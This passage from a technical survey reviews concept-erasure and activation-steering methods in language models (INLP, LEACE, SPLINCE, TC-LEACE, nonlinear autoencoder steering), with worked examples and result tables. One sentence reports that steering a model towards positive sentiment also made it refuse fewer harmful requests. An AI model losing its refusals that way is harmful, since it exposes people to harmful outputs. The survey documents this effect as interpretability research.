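| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.09 with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a linear probe can find information that the rest of the model doesn't need, at least in linear form.

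The dependency result is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations was nearly as destructive as removing the ones that INLP chose.

The kinds of error BERT made are more convincing evidence that it uses part of speech than the size of the drop in accuracy. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the word from BERT, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". One would expect such errors from a model that had lost part-of-speech information.

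The control with correct labels is harder to interpret because retraining the output layer raises accuracy by itself. This is why accuracy after removing coarse part of speech rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. Adding the labels to unedited activations and retraining also gained three to four points. The control shows that a retrained output layer can compensate for the removed information, but the main experiment uses BERT's original output layer.

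Elazar and colleagues also found that later layers recovered information removed from earlier ones. When they erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. An early edit may therefore have little effect on the output because later layers recovered the information, and Elazar and colleagues warn against reading the results as strictly causal.

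### Probes that remove the wrong features

INLP deletes whatever its probes use, and a probe may use features that have nothing to do with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly.

For example, let an activation be $(g,\, t)$, where $g$ depends on a person's gender and $t$ on their profession. The women are at $(1,\, 1)$ and $(3,\, -1)$ and the men at $(-1,\, -1)$ and $(-3,\, 1)$, with equal numbers at each point. The first entry alone identifies gender, but a boundary based only on it is 1 away from the nearest points. Giving both entries equal weight puts every point 1.41 from the boundary. An SVM maximises the distance to the nearest points, so it learns the weights $(1,\, 1)$, even though profession and gender are unrelated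 in this data.

Projecting out those weights gives

$$(g,\, t) \;\to\; \left(\tfrac{g - t}{2},\; \tfrac{t - g}{2}\right).$$

The people at $(1,\, 1)$ and $(-1,\, -1)$ end up at $(0,\, 0)$. A classifier that predicts profession from the second entry alone never used gender, but it can no longer classify half the people. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender. The class means are $(2,\, 0)$ and $(-2,\, 0)$, so mean projection would delete only the first entry and leave profession intact.

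Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had made to ignore a concept by training each one only on examples with the same value of that concept. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. They varied the correlation between task labels and concept labels in the data they gave to INLP.

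Erasing the concept reduced accuracy even though the classifiers did not use it. Accuracy on the contradiction task fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero, and accuracy on both tweet tasks fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would therefore have wrongly indicated that all three classifiers used the concept. Comparing these drops with the effect of erasing random directions may not reveal the mistake, because random directions are less likely than a probe's weights to contain information needed for the task.

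Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before. Kumar and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a classifier had to detect number words in a sentence, with sentence length as the concept to remove. In one setting, the two labels agreed 80% of the time. By the time task accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. The first projections had mixed length into the features that the classifier used. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a removal method doesn't make a classifier depend on a concept it previously ignored.

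### Repeating the tests with smaller edits

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated amnesic probing on BERT with less destructive erasers. The table shows how often BERT predicted a visible word correctly after each edit, with the result of removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Unedited BERT scored 94.1%.

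| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

The basic finding holds for all three properties, since removing each one with mean projection or LEACE hurts performance more than removing random directions. But the effects are much smaller than in the original study. For coarse part of speech, the drop is 7 points with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, compared with 32 originally. In the repeated INLP runs, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property itself for two of the three properties, so those runs give no evidence that BERT uses those two.

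Even the remaining drops in accuracy include some damage from the edits. New probes for the dependency label reached only 14.3% accuracy after either mean projection or LEACE, but BERT's accuracy fell by 15 points with mean projection and only 7 with LEACE. Linear information about the label can't explain the difference, because both edits had removed it. The 7-point drop is the better estimate of how much BERT uses that information, though it may also include some damage.

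Many researchers still use the older method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited INLP without mentioning either alternative.

The choice of eraser can also change at which layers a concept seems to matter. *LEACE* reports its own version of the experiment, which erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP, whereas erasing with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11.

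### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

If later layers can rebuild an erased concept, an obvious response is concept scrubbing from *LEACE*, which erases the concept at every layer. Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the original model can't just be applied together, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. The method therefore fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through that layer, and fits the next eraser to the result.

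The experiment removed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. It used about 4 million tokens of text, labelled by a tagging program, to fit the erasers and used another 4 million for evaluation. The table gives each model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting tokens by frequency alone.

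| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | Spectral removal | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
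| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. It also notes that spectral removal alone would have overestimated this reliance, because that method damages more of the other content.

But the same reasoning applies to LEACE's own figures. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing with LEACE left predictions worse than those of a frequency table, which has no information about context. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain all of that, so some of the loss must come from damage to other features or from giving later layers activations unlike those in training.

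The random control is also fairly weak. Part of speech takes up fewer than 20 dimensions, and LLaMA 7B's activations have 4,096, so random directions will usually miss anything important. A stronger control would use random edits that disturb unrelated text as much as the real edit does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses such a control for steering vectors.

Part of speech is also an easy concept to test, since a model could hardly write grammatical English without information about it. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts, with predictions about specific changes in behaviour.

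### Removing a value compared with setting one

If researchers remove information that a model uses, they can expect the model to get worse, but other damage can also cause this. They can predict a particular wrong answer if they use a counterfactual intervention, which reverses the information, instead of a nullifying one, which removes it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds on subject–verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be "locks", because "boy" is singular. They tried to remove or reverse the subject's number without affecting the number of the nearer noun, "keys".

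They checked each edit with separate probes trained on unedited activations. Completeness measures how close the probe for the subject's number comes to the intended answer, which is 50% singular and 50% plural after a removal and 100% the opposite number after a reversal. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

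| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | sets the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

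The three nonlinear methods train a small neural network as a probe and adjust the activation until the network predicts the chosen value. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the difference between the two methods comes from what they do with those classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. "The boy" has a plural counterpart, but no English noun lacks number, so a nullified activation doesn't correspond to any real input, and the probes used for checking weren't trained on anything like it.

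The constant shift from an uncentred projection could also lower the completeness score, so the score of 0.33 does not prove that the information survived. The score is still a bad sign for the experiment, because BERT's output layer receives the same shifted activations, which are unlike those it was trained on.

Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable methods changed BERT's answers more. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. The comparison between methods is uneven because perfectly removing number makes BERT guess, which lowers its accuracy to about 50%, while perfectly reversing number lowers it to nearly 0%. AlterRep came close to a full reversal at most settings. This is strong evidence because general damage would leave BERT guessing between the two verb forms and couldn't make it wrong nearly every time.

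The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. So results for linear edits at the last layer may not hold in the middle of a network, where people usually steer.

### When an edit works in the wrong place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a model must represent a concept at some location if setting the concept there changes behaviour as predicted. They used the truthfulness experiment of Li and colleagues with Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. As before, probes selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and the edit added a difference in means at each. This improved answers far more than the same kind of edit at random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. The results seemed to be strong evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

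Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference in means with edits trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention outputs of the whole model, but at random heads it often worked just as well. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random. At five of them, none of which had high probe accuracy, an edit was as effective as fine-tuning.

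The trained edit has a read direction and a write direction, like an eraser. In layer $l$ it adds

$$(a_l \cdot o_l)\, W_l\, b_l,$$

where $o_l$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer and $W_l$ is the matrix that combines them. Wang and Veitch restricted only $b_l$ to the chosen heads. The read vector $a_l$ could use every head in the layer, so an edit at a random head may have drawn on information from better-informed neighbours. Even so, a successful edit at a head doesn't show that the head normally carries truthfulness.

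Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown a related problem for edits along a single direction. Their test, activation patching, takes the component along a unit vector $v$ from one input, A, and puts it into another, B:

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

If B then produces A's output, $v$ seems to carry whatever distinguishes the two inputs, but $v$ can also pass this test by combining two unrelated directions. The disconnected direction differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The dormant direction would affect later layers if it changed, but it has the same value for both inputs.

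Suppose the first entry of an activation is disconnected and the second is dormant, with $x_A = (1,\, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1,\, 0)$. Patching along $v = (1,\, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$x_B' = (-1,\, 0) + (1,\, 1) = (0,\, 1).$$

The patch uses the difference in the first entry to change the second. This changes the model's output, even though before the edit neither entry contributed to any difference in how the model treated A and B.

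Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a real model, on the task of choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. Earlier research had found that a certain layer contributed almost nothing to this task, but gradient descent still found a direction in that layer that appeared to encode the positions of the names. They think such directions are common inside a transformer's MLP layers (the parts that process each token position separately), because many directions have no effect on the output of the layer's final matrix. They think the problem is less likely in the activations passed between layers, where most steering takes place.

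The effect also helps explain why editing a model's facts can work in unexpected places. Other researchers had found that a small change to a weight matrix can make a model state a new fact, whether or not that matrix stored the original fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such a change, so the weight change can also work through a dormant pathway.

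More recent work supports a cautious reading of steering results. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered Llama with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being told to. The right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four other directions of equal length ranged from $-0.32$ to 0.09, so the direction mattered. But when the task stayed the same and the output labels stood for different answers, the unedited models followed the new labels, while the steering effect didn't reverse. Part of the vector's effect was therefore to make particular words more likely, whether or not they were correct.

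*How Far Can You Steer?* similarly concludes that the steering effect is specific to the learned direction, but that this direction need not be the model's only representation of the behaviour. Across 109 combinations of settings, steering moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. Vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts just as much all had effects near zero.

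### Erasing and adding along the same direction

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding a direction and erasing it as complementary edits. Adding tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and erasing provides evidence on whether it is necessary. A direction can pass both tests, only one, or neither. The table gives an experiment that shows each outcome, or the closest match.

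| | Adding changes behaviour | Adding does not |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing changes behaviour | "Derailed" responses in *From Behavior to Mechanism* | No full example found. Part-of-speech scrubbing shows the effect of erasing but didn't test adding |
| Erasing does not | Closest match: the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues | Closest matches: phrase boundaries in BERT, and the rotation direction in *Knocked Off Course* |

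*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a clear case in which adding and erasing a direction both work. Adding the direction produced a type of response called a derail. Erasing it reduced derails from 21 to 9 out of 50 responses in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Erasing a random direction left 19 and 23 derails, even though it changed the wording of most responses. The two halves computed the direction from different examples, and the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82.

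Passing both tests still doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. The misleading $v$ in the two-entry example passes both. Adding it raises the dormant entry, and projecting it out turns $(1,\, 0)$ into $(0.5,\, -0.5)$, which lowers that entry. The tests also overlap when the projection isn't centred, because erasing then includes some adding.

Adding a dormant direction can change the output even though erasing it doesn't. In the example, erasing $(0,\, 1)$ does nothing because the second entry is already 0 for every input, but adding it changes the output. The model can respond to the direction but doesn't use it on these inputs. The same result could also occur with a direction the model does use, if later layers restore the concept from redundant information elsewhere after the erasure. Probing the later layers after the erasure would help distinguish a dormant direction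 from a redundant one.

Attention offers one way that erasing a concept could affect a model when adding a vector doesn't. An attention head scores every token position and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose two positions get scores of 2 and 0 according to how strongly each carries a concept, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same vector at both positions might raise the scores to 7 and 5, which would leave the weights unchanged. Erasing the concept makes the scores equal, so both weights become 0.5. Adding the vector at only one position would change the weights, so whether steering fails can depend on where the vector is added.

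Phrase boundaries in BERT are a partial example of a direction that has no effect whether it is added or erased. Probes could detect them and erasing them did no harm, but Elazar and colleagues didn't try adding them. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tested a different intervention, on models that control robots from camera images. A probe could read from the activations how far the robot had been rotated, so the experimenters replaced that component with its value from a mirrored input. In one set of tests, this reproduced 0.2% or less of the mirrored input's effect on the robot's turn in each of three datasets. Replacing a component is different from adding or erasing it, but if the turn had depended on that direction, the replacement should have reproduced more of the effect.

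In the two-entry example, the inputs differ only in the disconnected entry, so the difference in means is $\delta = (2,\, 0)$, and neither adding nor erasing it affects the output. The worst-case theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the model's own score predicts the labels better than a constant guess, and this model's output depends only on the second entry, which is the same for every input. A probe would still classify these inputs perfectly, so an experimenter can't use probe accuracy to check whether the theorem's assumption holds.

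## Correlated concepts and information that linear methods miss

The difference in means $\delta$ contains everything that differs on average between the two classes, whether or not it belongs to the concept. Suppose someone wants a gender vector and collects biographies of equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the men and only 20% of the women are professors. Part of $\delta$ then points towards "professor".

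### When δ contains a second concept

Let the first entry of an activation be 1 for men and $-1$ for women, and the second be 1 for professors and $-1$ for everyone else. If the men average $(1,\, 0.6)$ and the women $(-1,\, -0.6)$, the difference in means is $\delta = (2,\, 1.2)$. Adding $\delta$ to a woman who isn't a professor, at $(-1,\, -1)$, gives $(1,\, 0.2)$, whose second entry is on the professors' side of zero.

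In general, let $\gamma$ be the change in the activation when only gender changes, and $\tau$ the change when only profession does. If the two changes simply add up, then

$$\delta = \gamma + \rho\,\tau,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of men who are professors minus the share of women who are, here 0.6. An obvious remedy is to compute the difference in means separately within each profession and average the results, or to resample the biographies until $\rho$ is zero. Either gives $\gamma = (2,\, 0)$. The worst-case theorem then covers scores that predict gender in the balanced data. A score that depends only on profession no longer qualifies, so the theorem doesn't force the vector to move it.

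Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report a severe case of this problem in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. The model answered "entailment" every time, even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". They then built a steering vector from the mean activations on successful and failed answers. Adding it at a late layer raised accuracy on the contradiction items from 0% to 100%.

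However, success on those items was almost the same as answering "contradiction", so the vector could have captured the answer label rather than the logic. To test this, Yuan and Vlachos added the vector on items that the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. A vector from principal component analysis lowered accuracy to 44.2%, so the problem came more from the data than from the formula. Yuan and Vlachos list balancing the successes and failures by answer label as a possible remedy.

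Balancing removes correlations from the dataset, but the model's directions for different concepts may still overlap. If later layers compute profession partly from the first entry, even $\gamma$ shifts the result. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites such a case from Zou and colleagues, in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

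*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) measures the overlap between steering vectors with the matrix $G$ of their inner products, and corrects for it with the inverse of $G$. This can overcorrect when the vectors come from correlated data. In the example, the difference in means for profession is $(1.2,\, 2)$. The vector that raises the inner product with the gender vector and leaves the inner product with the profession vector unchanged is a multiple of $(1,\, -0.6)$, and adding it makes everyone's representation less professor-like. The correction works only if the model reads each concept along its steering vector, which for profession is $(1.2,\, 2)$.

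*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each activation from the positive examples with a near neighbour among the negative ones and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It then steers with each direction the autoencoder finds to determine that direction's effect. If neighbours tend to share a profession, subtracting one from the other should cancel some of the unwanted content before it reaches the autoencoder.

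### Erasing gender and keeping profession

Every eraser that achieves linear guardedness deletes $\delta$, so it also deletes some information about profession. In the example, LEACE turns $(x_1,\, x_2)$ into $(0,\; x_2 - 0.6\,x_1)$. Pont and Garth call this loss interference and measure it as the fraction by which erasing one concept with LEACE lowers a probe's score for another. With a least-squares probe, the interference here is $\rho^2 = 0.36$. They also trained a transformation that separates the concepts before erasure. It raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 21.89 points on average and left about as much of the erased concept behind.

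Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, changed the eraser itself. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), adds a second constraint to LEACE's. If $Y$ is the label to preserve, here profession, the matrix $P$ must satisfy

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, Y).$$

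Among the matrices that meet both constraints, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the activations least. For binary labels, a solution exists unless the two covariances are parallel. The edit then has the same form as LEACE, but its read direction $b$ must be perpendicular to $\mathrm{Cov}(x, Y)$. In the example, $b$ is proportional to $(1,\, -0.6)$. The table shows where each group ends up. The last column is for an eraser that removes gender separately within each profession.

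| Group | Share | Before | LEACE | SPLINCE | Within professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, professors | 40% | $(1,\, 1)$ | $(0,\, 0.4)$ | $(0.375,\, 0.625)$ | $(0.6,\, 1)$ |
| Men, others | 10% | $(1,\, -1)$ | $(0,\, -1.6)$ | $(-1.5,\, -2.5)$ | $(-0.6,\, -1)$ |
| Women, professors | 10% | $(-1,\, 1)$ | $(0,\, 1.6)$ | $(1.5,\, 2.5)$ | $(0.6,\, 1)$ |
| Women, others | 40% | $(-1,\, -1)$ | $(0,\, -0.4)$ | $(-0.375,\, -0.625)$ | $(-0.6,\, -1)$ |

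LEACE and SPLINCE keep the same single number, $x_2 - 0.6\,x_1$, and differ only in where they put it and how they scale it. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that two erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained on their output without a penalty on its weights. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the retraining includes a penalty or if there is no retraining, as with the layers after an edit in a language model.

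Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case on the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the factual information. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

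| Model | Stereotype: no edit | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: no edit | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE preserved the factual effect better than LEACE in all three models, though it still lost some of the effect in Llama 3 8B. In the other two, it made the effect considerably stronger than in the unedited model. This happens because some of the original covariance with the factual score came through the stereotype. SPLINCE's constraints require it to remove that part but keep the total, so it has to amplify the rest. In the worked example, changing only a person's profession moves the second entry by 2 before the edit and by 3.125 after it.

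Linear guardedness may also explain why every stereotype figure drops slightly below 1, which means the edited models lean against the stereotype. The log-odds of "he" over "she" are a linear function of the last-layer activation, so after erasure they have no covariance with the stereotype score. If the stereotype and factual scores are positively correlated and the model still uses the factual score, the covariance can be zero only if the stereotype score has a negative weight.

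Holstege and colleagues say that they lack a theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where people usually steer. They don't propose it as a steering method. A steering vector derived from it would still have $\delta$ as its write direction, including the part of $\delta$ related to professors.

### Gender within each profession

After LEACE, men and women in the example both average zero, as guardedness requires. But among professors the men are at 0.4 and the women at 1.6, and among the others the men are at $-1.6$ and the women at $-0.4$. Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore determine their gender from this value without error.

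*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score's average differs by $d$ between professors and others, but is the same for men and women within each profession. Since men are more often professors, their overall average exceeds the women's by $\rho\,d$. Guardedness requires this gap to be zero, so $\rho$ or $d$ must be zero. Therefore, if the labels are correlated, erased activations that keep a linear profession signal must also keep a linear gender signal within at least one profession.

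SPLINCE can't avoid this because it keeps the profession signal by design, and nonlinear erasure can't avoid it either. He et al. show that if erased activations are fully independent of gender but still carry information about a correlated task, they must depend on gender once the task label is known.

They propose a different goal. Their method, TC-LEACE, requires zero covariance with the concept within each task class but allows any information about the concept that the task label reveals. It applies LEACE to two concepts at once, one for each class, so it deletes up to two directions. In the example it returns $(0.6\,x_2,\; x_2)$, which contains only information about profession.

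He and colleagues tested it on activations from an image model trained on chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC on new patients, where 0.5 is chance.

| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
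|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, better of both | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE mainly reduced the linear probe's performance. Pneumothoraces that doctors had treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones, just as male professors moved closer to the boundary in the example. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost performance.

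TC-LEACE didn't reduce leakage on new patients, though. Images with a tube but no pneumothorax were rare, so it had only about 100 from which to estimate a direction. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, the linear probe's AUROC within the two diagnoses was 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. They also tested 85 pairs of celebrity-face attributes, and TC-LEACE helped noticeably only when the two attributes were strongly associated. Its benefit across all pairs was not statistically significant in the planned test.

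The study is about sharing data safely and includes no steering, but its algebra also applies to steering. TC-LEACE writes along the differences in means within each task class. In the example there is only one such direction, $(1,\, 0)$, so the eraser's write direction is the balanced steering vector $\gamma$. If the difference between men and women isn't the same among professors as among others, there are two vectors, and anyone steering would have to pick one for each input or use an average.

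### What equal means leave behind

The face experiments also show that nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of a concept after linear erasure. After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting. On new faces, they scored 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. On the X-rays, He and colleagues also tried subtracting the part of the activations that the label predicts, as Oracle LEACE does. This made the tube easier for neural networks to detect within each diagnosis than it was in the unedited activations, raising AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142.

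For steering, the counterpart of this leftover information is a concept whose effect on the activation depends on the rest of the input. Let $u$ be 1 for a review of a comedy and $-1$ for a drama, let $s$ be 1 for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one, and let

$$x = (u,\; s\,u).$$

Multiplying the two entries gives the sentiment exactly. But if comedies and dramas are equally common, both sentiment classes average $(0,\, 0)$, so $\delta$ is zero, LEACE changes nothing, and there is no vector to add. Turning a positive review into a negative one means subtracting 2 from the second entry for a comedy and adding 2 for a drama, so the edit has to depend on the input.

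### A decoder that restores the concept

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a pair of small neural networks to make such edits. The encoder $e$ turns an activation into a code of 512 numbers that should carry no information about the concept. The decoder $d$ takes the code and a concept value $c$ and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

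$$\lVert x - d(e(x),\, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),\, c),$$

averaged over the data. HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that, unlike covariance, is zero only when the code and the concept are fully independent. The decoder gets the concept for free, so the encoder can drop it without making the reconstruction worse.

Erasure keeps only the code, while steering gives the decoder a different value $c'$ and uses $d(e(x),\, c')$ as the new activation. Steering needs the decoder because the code has no concept value and isn't in a form the language model can use. In the film example, the encoder can keep only $u$, and the decoder can return $(u,\; c\,u)$. A positive comedy review at $(1,\, 1)$ has the code 1, and decoding it with $c' = -1$ gives $(1,\, -1)$, a negative comedy review.

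Simai and colleagues prove that the steering is exact under certain conditions. They assume that each activation comes from a concept value and some other content $u$, that different combinations give different activations, and that content and concept are independent. The networks must then meet two conditions:

- **Perfect reconstruction.** Decoding with the original concept value returns the original activation.
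- **Independence.** The code has the same distribution for every concept value.

They also need an asymmetry assumption, which is that no reshuffling of the possible contents leaves all their probabilities unchanged. In the film example, equal numbers of comedies and dramas would violate this assumption, and the encoder could keep the second entry, $s\,u$, instead of the first. Both conditions would still hold, because this code is also independent of sentiment and the decoder can rebuild the activation from a code $z$ as $(c\,z,\; z)$. But decoding the positive comedy review with $c' = -1$ now gives $(-1,\, 1)$, a negative review of a drama, so the steering changes the genre too. If 70% of the reviews were of comedies, the second entry would be 1 for 70% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, so independence would rule this encoder out.

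The proof generalises this. Reconstruction requires different contents to have different codes when the concept value is fixed, and independence requires the codes to have the same distribution for every concept value. So if some contents had different codes under two concept values, pairing the contents that share a code would reshuffle them without changing their probabilities. The asymmetry assumption rules this out. Each content therefore has the same code for every concept value, and when the concept value is changed, the decoder returns the same content with the new value.

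The two conditions also tie the method back to $\delta$. Consider the change that the decoder makes to a code $z$ when the concept goes from 0 to 1, and average it over all codes. Since codes have the same distribution in both classes,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(z, 1) - d(z, 0)\big] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid c = 1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid c = 0] = \delta.$$

The ideal decoder therefore gives a different steering vector for each input, and these vectors average to the difference in means. If the decoder were linear, with the concept adding only a constant, every input would get the same vector, $\delta$.

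Real data violate the independence assumption whenever the concept is correlated with information worth keeping, as in the professor problem. Simai and colleagues simulated this by making the concept increasingly dependent on one part of the content. The squared error between the steered vectors and their true counterparts rose gradually from 0.011 to 0.206, compared with about 1.5 without steering. A classifier recognised the target concept in 100% of the steered vectors throughout, so this common measure of success did not reveal the increase in error.

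### Toxicity at matched topicality

To test steering in a language model, Simai and colleagues trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B's final-layer activations, with labels for toxic and harmless prompts. Simply replacing each activation with $d(e(x),\, c')$ wrecked the text, raising perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original concept value did similar harm, so the cause was imperfect reconstruction and not the change of concept. They therefore kept the original activation and added only the difference between two decodings:

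$$x' = x + \beta\,\big[d(e(x),\, c') - d(e(x),\, c)\big],$$

with $c$ set to toxic and $c'$ to harmless at every step. Errors common to both decodings cancel. This version doesn't erase anything first, since all of $x$ stays in place. It is activation steering with a vector that depends on the input.

Stronger steering lowers toxicity but makes the text drift from the prompt. Simai and colleagues tried each method at several strengths and compared settings with similar topicality (how close the continuation is in meaning to the prompt). They used 1,000 prompts and 20-token continuations.

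| Method | Topicality | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.387 | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Mean matching | 0.358 | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| Activation addition | 0.335 | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.351 | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| Autoencoder | 0.352 | 0.074 | 3.81 |
| Activation addition, stronger | 0.301 | 0.047 | 4.98 |
| Mean and covariance matching, stronger | 0.302 | 0.034 | 5.28 |
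| Autoencoder, stronger | 0.303 | 0.037 | 4.77 |

At the gentler settings the autoencoder had the lowest toxicity, but scores of 0.074, 0.076 and 0.078 are too close to rank the methods on one run. At the stronger settings, mean and covariance matching had slightly lower toxicity than the autoencoder, 0.034 against 0.037, but clearly higher perplexity, so the autoencoder's advantage is mostly in fluency. At a still stronger setting, with topicality near 0.26, the fluency results are mixed. The autoencoder had lower perplexity than mean and covariance matching, 6.86 against 7.66, at the same toxicity of 0.018. Activation addition had the lowest perplexity, 6.60, but a toxicity of 0.029.

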